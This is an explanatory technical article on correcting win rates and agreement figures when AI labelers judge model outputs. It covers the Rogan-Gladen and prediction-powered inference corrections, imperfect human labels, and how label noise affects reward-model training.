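Developers often use an AI labeler to measure how often a new model beats an old one. A labeler that makes mistakes will get this win rate wrong even if it labels a million comparisons. Suppose the new model's output is better 60% of the time, and the labeler is 90% accurate whichever output is better. It chooses the new model on 90% of its true wins and 10% of its true losses:

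0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The raw win rate is 58%. Random mistakes pull it toward 50%, because there are more wins than losses to get wrong.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which face the same problem. Let w be the raw win rate, s the chance that the labeler chooses the new model when its output is better, and f the chance that it does so when its output is worse. Then

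true win rate = (w − f) / (s − f)

Here this gives (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8, which is 60%.

To use the formula, the developer has to estimate s and f from a calibration set of human-labeled comparisons. The formula divides any error in w by s − f, which is small for a weak labeler, so the result is then very uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive an interval that allows for uncertainty in all three quantities in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested it on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the labeler and a tenth of the comparisons as the calibration set. The correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, and the 95% intervals contained the rate based on human votes at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

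Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the win rate without estimating s and f. It takes the AI labeler's win rate on the full dataset and adds the average difference between the human and AI win rates on the calibration set. Suppose the AI labeler gives the new model 58% of 10,000 comparisons. On the 500 of those in the calibration set, people give it 61% and the AI labeler gives it 59%. The corrected rate is 58% plus the difference of 2 percentage points, or 60%.

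A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human win rate and adjusts it by a fraction, λ, of the difference between the AI labeler's two win rates:

human rate + λ × (AI rate on all comparisons − AI rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ is higher when AI and human labels match more closely, and it is about 0.79 for the labeler in the example. The table shows the standard error of the win rate for this labeler with 500 human labels and unlimited AI labels, assuming the human labels are correct.

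| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.7 points |
| PPI | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the calibration set is a random sample of the comparisons being measured. It also proves that, for two-way labels, no method that makes equally few assumptions can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the labeler's error rates and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the win rate.

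Rogan-Gladen is better when the calibration set comes from a different dataset. Suppose the developer reuses human labels from an earlier test in which the two models were evenly matched. People and the AI labeler would both have given each model 50%, so PPI would make no correction and leave the win rate at 58%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%, because the labeler's s and f are the same in both tests. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is generally biased when the true rate changes between the two datasets.

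### When the labeler treats two systems differently

Reusing a calibration set is safe only if the labeler makes mistakes at the same rates on the new comparisons. Suppose two models are evenly matched, but the AI labeler is biased toward the new model's style. It chooses the new model in 95% of the comparisons that model truly wins and 25% of those it truly loses, so the raw win rate is 60%. If a developer still uses the old values of 90% for s and 10% for f, the corrected win rate is 62.5%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw rate.

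Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions correctly, to find which model was more accurate. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw AI labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
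| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The labeler barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an s − f of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Assuming the same error rates for both models made an already wrong estimate worse and gave it an interval that overstated its certainty. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, and even its interval did not contain the true lead.

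Fiedler recommends estimating s − f for each system and checking whether the two values differ. This check can give a clear warning, as it does here, but passing it doesn't prove that shared error rates are safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in s − f could have been due to chance, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

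The simplest protection is to draw the calibration set from the comparisons being measured. PPI then stays unbiased no matter how the labeler's mistakes are distributed. If error rates vary with the kind of output, the developer can also estimate them separately for each kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes this option in its method.

### Correcting with imperfect human labels

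Both corrections treat the human labels as true. Go back to the labeler that is 90% accurate and reports a raw win rate of 58% when the true rate is 60%. Suppose the developer measures its accuracy against single raters who are right 83% of the time. The labeler will match them on 76% of comparisons, since 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 is 0.76. If the developer takes this for the labeler's accuracy, s is 0.76 and f is 0.24, and the formula gives

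(0.58 − 0.24) / (0.76 − 0.24) = 0.65

The corrected win rate of 65% is five points too high, while the uncorrected rate was only two points too low. The formula overcorrects because it counts the raters' mistakes as the AI labeler's.

The result can also be too low. If the developer estimates s and f separately on a random sample of the same comparisons, Rogan-Gladen and PPI both give 57%. This is how often raters choose the new model, which is lower than the true rate because their mistakes pull it toward 50%. It is the right answer if the developer wants to know how individual raters vote, but not if the target is the true label.

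Choi and colleagues propose a remedy. Experts first settle the correct label for a separate set of comparisons, which shows how often ordinary raters are right. The developer then works backward from the raters' labels to the truth. Suppose a rater and the AI labeler judge 1,000 comparisons, and the AI labeler chooses the new model on 580. The rater agrees on 455 of these and disagrees on 125. Let a be the number on which the AI labeler is right and b the number on which it is wrong. If the rater is right 83% of the time, then

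0.83a + 0.17b = 455

0.17a + 0.83b = 125

The solution is a = 540 and b = 40. The rater chose the new model on 566 of the 1,000 comparisons. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with the rater's own error rates gives (0.566 − 0.17) / 0.66, or 60%, so the new model truly wins 600 comparisons and loses 400. The AI labeler chose it on 540 of the 600 and 40 of the 400, so s is 90% and f is 10%, as they should be.

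The correction assumes that the experts' labels are correct, that raters are as accurate on these comparisons as on the ones the experts judged, and that the raters' errors and the AI labeler's errors are conditionally independent. If the raters and the AI labeler tend to make the same mistakes, the calculation counts some of the AI labeler's errors as correct.

Choi and colleagues' remedy also needs many expert labels. With 100 of them, the corrected human win rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, however many comparisons the raters judge. If those 100 are a random sample of the comparisons being measured, the developer can get a smaller standard error, 4.9 points, by ignoring the raters and counting how often the experts prefer the new model. Combining the 100 expert labels with the AI labels through PPI++ reduces it to about 3.0 points and does not require independent errors. The remedy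 therefore makes most sense when the expert labels come from an earlier project and nobody can collect new ones.

### How many human labels an AI labeler can save

PPI++ lets a developer reach the same precision with fewer human labels, but the saving has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even unlimited AI labels cannot multiply the value of the human ones by more than

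1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. This holds for any unbiased method that uses a random sample of human labels and treats the labeler as a black box.

If each model wins half the time and the labeler has no position bias, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. With a labeler that matches the human labels 90% of the time, each human label is equivalent to at most 2.8 human labels used alone. With 85% agreement, the limit is 2.0. At the 76% agreement with single raters in the earlier examples, it is 1.4, so 500 human labels are equivalent to at most 685.

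Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the AI labeler. If the labeler agrees with the true scores no more often than the model succeeds, the limit is at most 2. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the labeler judges 90% of its answers correctly. The labeler then makes as many mistakes as the model, so even if it catches every wrong answer, it also rejects an equal number of right ones. In that case, half of its rejections are mistaken and the limit is 1.8.

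The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the labeler, the limit was below 2 for all six models tested. On MMLU's exam questions, it clearly exceeded 2 only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when judging an output is much easier than producing it. The same limits apply to crowdworkers if the developer treats expert labels as the truth.

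Choi and colleagues' results look even worse. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of AI models they tested on one exam needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, and none did on another exam. With Claude Sonnet 5 checking GPT-5.5's answers, the audit would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. However, they used Rogan-Gladen, which can do worse than human labels alone. PPI++ with the best λ avoids this problem because it gives a useless labeler no weight.

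Human labels are still necessary when the agreement rate is high. Dorner and colleagues prove that an AI labeler that agrees with human labels 90% of the time can overstate one model's win rate by ten points and understate another's by ten. Without further assumptions, raw AI labels are guaranteed to rank the two models correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than 20 points.

### What a validation report should state

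Fiedler ends with a checklist for reporting scores from AI labelers. The list below combines that checklist with what readers need to know when the human labels are also uncertain.

1. The definition of the true label, in one sentence, and the population or experts whose judgment it refers to.

2. How the researchers chose the comparisons, which models wrote the outputs, and what happened to ties and low-confidence labels.

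3. Who the raters were, how many judged each comparison, and whether they worked alone and without seeing the AI labels.

4. The exact version of the AI labeler, its instructions, and whether it saw each pair in both orders.

5. Separate agreement rates for two raters, for the AI labeler with a single rater, and for the AI labeler with any pooled label. If experts discussed their labels, the report should give their agreement before and after.

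6. The estimated accuracy of the raters and the AI labeler, the method behind the estimates, and the AI labeler's error rate for each true label.

7. A 95% interval, what kinds of uncertainty it includes, and how the estimates change if raters and the AI labeler share mistakes.

8. For a win rate, both the raw and corrected figures, the correction method, and the source and size of the calibration set. If the study compares several systems, it should report the AI labeler's error rates for each one.

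9. The individual labels, with an anonymous code for each rater, so that other researchers can fit a different model or use a different definition of the true label.

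## What published agreement figures show about AI feedback

In 2024, Lee and colleagues reported that PaLM 2 L, an older Google language model, matched human labels on 78.0% of pairs of Reddit summaries. OpenAI's raters and researchers had agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs from the same dataset. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model "performs well in absolute terms". They may be right, but the model and human figures come from different sets of pairs.

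### Confident labels and ordinary ones

The 78% figure covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, scoring 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. This filter and random sampling left between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs. The 73% to 77% range excludes ties but includes pairs on which people had only a slight preference. People probably agree more often when at least one of them is confident, so the AI labeler had an easier test than the raters did.

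Ignoring the mismatch could make the AI labeler look more accurate than a person when it is less accurate. If we ignore it and assume independent errors and equal difficulty, the two-party formula gives an accuracy of 84% to 87% for the raters and 88% to 91% for the AI labeler. But if people would have agreed with each other on 80% of the high-confidence pairs, the raters would be right on 89% of those pairs and the AI labeler on 86%.

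| Human agreement on the high-confidence pairs | Each rater's accuracy | AI labeler's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 77% | 87% | 88% |
| 78% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |
| 85% | 92% | 83% |

The 80% figure is a plausible assumption, because Stiennon and colleagues' confidence filter aimed for 80% agreement with the researchers, and Lee and colleagues used a simpler version of that filter. Which of the two accuracies is higher depends on whether human agreement on these pairs is below or above 78%.

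The most useful missing number is how often a second rater would agree with the same confident labels. Researchers could probably calculate it from OpenAI's dataset, which records each rater's confidence and includes several labels for some pairs.

Using the best-performing instructions also favors the AI labeler slightly. The 78% agreement rate comes from the best of 11 versions that Lee and colleagues tried for summaries, and the worst reached 69.8%. With this many pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the best version is practically tied with the runner-up at 77.5%.

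A bigger concern is that the researchers trained their reward model on AI labels for the whole training set, including pairs that people had been unsure about. The 78% therefore describes the labeler's performance only on the easier pairs.

### Measuring both rates on the same summaries

Rafailov and colleagues avoided this mismatch in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name (DPO). They asked volunteers to compare Reddit summaries from several models with summaries from a model trained by an older method, PPO. They also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs with two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the important points, and in the concise prompt, they also asked for one without unimportant details.

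Two of the comparisons had more than one human label per pair. One tested the DPO model, and the other tested the PPO model against a copy of itself set to produce much more random wording.

| | DPO model against PPO model | Randomized PPO model against PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 65% | 87% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple instructions | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise instructions | 67% | 85% |
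| People prefer the first model | 58% | 17% |
| GPT-4 prefers the first model, simple instructions | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-4 prefers the first model, concise instructions | 54% | 12% |

For the DPO comparison, the formula gives an accuracy of 77% for people and 81% or 87% for GPT-4, depending on its instructions. But with 272 responses, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so GPT-4's lead could be due to chance. Rafailov and colleagues conclude only that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, which is a fair reading of the data.

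The rates in the last column are high partly because people usually chose the ordinary PPO model. A labeler that always chose that model, without reading either summary, would match a person 83% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.54 between two people and 0.40 to 0.45 between GPT-4 and a person.

In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often with the simple instructions than with the concise ones, but its overall verdict was less accurate. People preferred the DPO model 58% of the time, while GPT-4 with the simple instructions preferred it only 47% of the time and so picked the wrong winner. With the concise instructions, its overall verdict was much closer to people's. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries, and the simple instructions did not correct for this. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise version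 for their main results.

### Current AI labelers

Many recent studies report agreement both among people and between people and an AI labeler. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, used an automated grader to choose between finished pieces of work. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an AI labeler chose the more persuasive of two arguments. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked which of two responses put more emphasis on a given value.

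| Task | Two people agree | AI labeler agrees with people | Human labels used to score the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 71% | 66% | Expert graders |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 72% | Majority vote |
| Emphasis on a value | 64% | 70% | Majority vote |

The AI labeler scores lower than people in the first row and higher in the other two, but scoring against a majority gave it an advantage in those two. For *GDPval*, if ties were rare and errors independent, the experts would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. The grader is still useful because experts took more than an hour per comparison on average.

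*STATe-of-Thoughts* also makes a fairer comparison, between the AI labeler and a held-out human rater. In 84.1% of cases, the AI agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the held-out person did. This suggests the AI is a reasonable substitute for a person on this task, but the figure counts ties as successes for the AI, so a person might also do at least as well as the AI in most cases.

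In the study of emphasis, the AI labeler's kappa with the majority was 0.51, compared with 0.41 among people. Pooling the human labels into a majority vote could explain most of that gap. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* kept the texts and AI labels the same and replaced individual human labels with majority votes, which raised alpha by an average of 0.08. The study of emphasis also left out a rater whose labels barely correlated with those of the other raters or the AI labeler. That person may have been careless, but removing people who disagree with an AI labeler makes the labeler look better whether or not their labels are wrong.

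*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) treats agreement between human experts as the ceiling for a model's agreement with them. Experts judging improvements to user interfaces had an average kappa of 0.724 with one another. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.48 with their majority vote and GPT-5.5 had 0.591, which the paper describes as 67% and 82% of the human ceiling. But if errors are independent and both labels are equally common, a labeler that made no errors would have a kappa of √0.724, or 0.85, with a single expert, and a higher kappa with the majority vote. GPT-5.4 would therefore have reached at most 56% of the kappa of an error-free labeler, and GPT-5.5 at most 69%.

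Agreement rates are harder to compare when raters can choose a tie. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for dementia care, an AI labeler matched the majority of three raters 81.3% of the time on 400 pairs. The two-party formula does not apply because these raters could choose a tie. The kappa of 0.64 better shows how far the labeler's agreement exceeded chance.

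*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three recent open-weight models on MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers labeled each pair of chatbot answers. The table covers pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers.

| AI labeler | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
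| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These rates are not comparable to the much higher 78% for PaLM 2 L. Ties count as a third label here, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so a tie-breaking rule decided the expert "majority" about half the time.

All three models agreed slightly more with the crowdworkers, though in an analysis of all the pairs the difference was no longer statistically clear for two of them. The AI labeler in Narayanan's study of SummEval agreed much more with the experts, so developers can't assume that AI labelers generally agree more with one group.

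When the experts agreed among themselves and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha estimates that with 20 chatbots spread over the same range of win rates, switching from one group's labels to the other's would almost certainly change the ranking. Stable rankings of a few models are therefore weak evidence that individual labels are reliable.

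Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of raters. Reversing the order of the answers reversed the models' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the required format of one model's verdicts, its new labels matched its earlier ones on just 47% of 500 pairs. An agreement rate for "Qwen" or "GPT-5.5" thus applies to a particular setup. Newer models are also not always better, as He and colleagues found with software.

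Filters like the one in the PaLM 2 case are still common. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, started with three to five raters per pair. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. With only two possible labels, any five raters must include three who agree, even if they all choose at random. HelpSteer3's scale is finer, so the effect is weaker, but agreement among the remaining labels will still be too high. To compare an AI labeler with a person on such data, researchers should set aside one rater's labels before applying the filter.

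### Why random mistakes do less harm in training

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and produce very different reward models. Suppose people prefer an accurate summary to one with a false detail 90% of the time. If a labeler reverses 20% of their choices at random, the accurate summary still wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would still give the accurate summary a higher score, but its lead would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.0. In general, if a share e of labels is reversed at random, every preference keeps its direction as long as e is below one half, and its distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Learning a slight preference equally well takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are reversed and 6.3 times as many when 30% are.

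A labeler that always chooses the longer summary will also be wrong on 20% of pairs if the longer one is better 80% of the time. But all of its mistakes favor the longer summary, so more labels only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length. Further training then pushes the summarizing model toward longer summaries, and cases where the longer one is worse may become more common than in the original data.

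Experiments with random errors broadly fit this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, where the preferred answers are known. The model chose the better answer 80.4% of the time with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, 72.2% with 75%, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all the labels were random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and reward models still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, though less closely. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more data.

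Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that the damage from wrong labels can be hard to see from a reward model's accuracy alone. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of chatbot answers and trained two kinds of reward model. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

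The correlation between the scores and length also rose with the share of reversed labels, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, when the labels contained no information about quality. Random errors can therefore lead to a consistent bias if a reward model relies on simple cues. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained on half-reversed labels did no better than a random pick, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

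The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest gaps. Reversing every close pair is harsher than the errors most labelers would make, because someone who guesses on close pairs still gets half of them right. Even so, the result is a reason to check AI labels on the close pairs that Lee and colleagues' filter removed.

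There is less evidence on consistent errors in human labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may shift their judgments in the same direction, and that a reward model would learn the shift as if it were a real preference. The argument follows from the mathematics of reward models, but it does not show how large such shifts are in practice. The "systematic shift" that *Beyond Binary Preferences* found harmless was a change in how raters used the scale, not a consistent preference for worse answers, so it does not settle the question.

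Adding a few human labels to a large set of biased AI labels does not generally remove the bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it during training:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels) on the small set

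The loss measures how badly the model being trained fits the labels. The method applies the idea of prediction-powered inference to training instead of a win rate. It also gives some human-labeled pairs more weight if different models wrote the outputs in the two sets. In tests on summaries, dialogue and movie reviews, it did better than simply mixing the labels. However, it treats the human labels as accurate, so it would preserve any mistakes the raters consistently make.

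### Whether better labels produce better summaries

Besides measuring agreement rates, Lee and colleagues trained summarizing models on labels from different sources. People then compared these models' summaries with those from the starting model, which had been trained on Reddit summaries but not on feedback.

| Source of labels | Agreement with confident human labels | Win rate over starting model | Win rate adjusted for length |
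|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |
| Human raters | – | 73% | 61% |

The difference between 71% and 73% is not statistically significant, and when people compared the two models directly, they preferred each one half the time. For a developer who only wants summaries that people like, this is better evidence for AI feedback than the 78% agreement rate, but it is not evidence that the AI labels were as accurate as the human ones. The reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human labels 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, although the second had an advantage because the same kind of raters supplied both its training labels and the test labels.

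Much of both models' success came from writing longer summaries. These averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and the estimated win rates fell by 12 points when Lee and colleagues adjusted for length. Longer summaries may be better, but if people and the AI labeler both overrate length, a human evaluation will count that error as an improvement.

More surprisingly, the model trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest labeler, did nearly as well. If we again assume that people would agree on 80% of the high-confidence pairs, PaLM 2 XS was right on only 66% of them. Many of the labeler's errors may have been close to random. When the researchers reversed the order of the summaries, it chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and a reward model can't learn a preference for a position because it scores one summary at a time.

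A second experiment suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues trained two models on PaLM 2 L's labels, one on labels produced with basic instructions (76.1% agreement) and the other on labels produced with the best instructions (78.0%). People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length, which is a large effect for a difference of 1.9 points in agreement. However, the reward model used for the preferred summaries matched held-out human labels less often than the other (74.2% against 77.9%). The better instructions may have removed a harmful kind of mistake, or one training run may have gone better. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two models are too few for a general conclusion.

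A pair can also have an accurate label but teach a reward model little. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used pairs from OpenAI's Reddit data that several raters had labeled. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 chose the same summary on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, selected for high agreement, for low agreement, for a balanced range of agreement, or at random.

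The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with the SummEval experts' ratings, and the table shows the rank correlations.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
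| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement pairs were best for teaching factual consistency, while the balanced set did better on coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. The labels on low-agreement pairs, however, are close to random.

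Gooding and Mansoor recommend training reward models on pairs with a range of agreement levels, and summarizing models trained with the balanced reward model got the highest scores. Those scores came from ROUGE, a crude measure of quality that counts words shared with a reference summary. In the table, the random set has the highest average correlation, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the balanced and high-agreement sets. The correlations probably compare averages for only 16 summarization systems, so these differences may mean little. The low-agreement set's poor results are more convincing because it did worst on every criterion.
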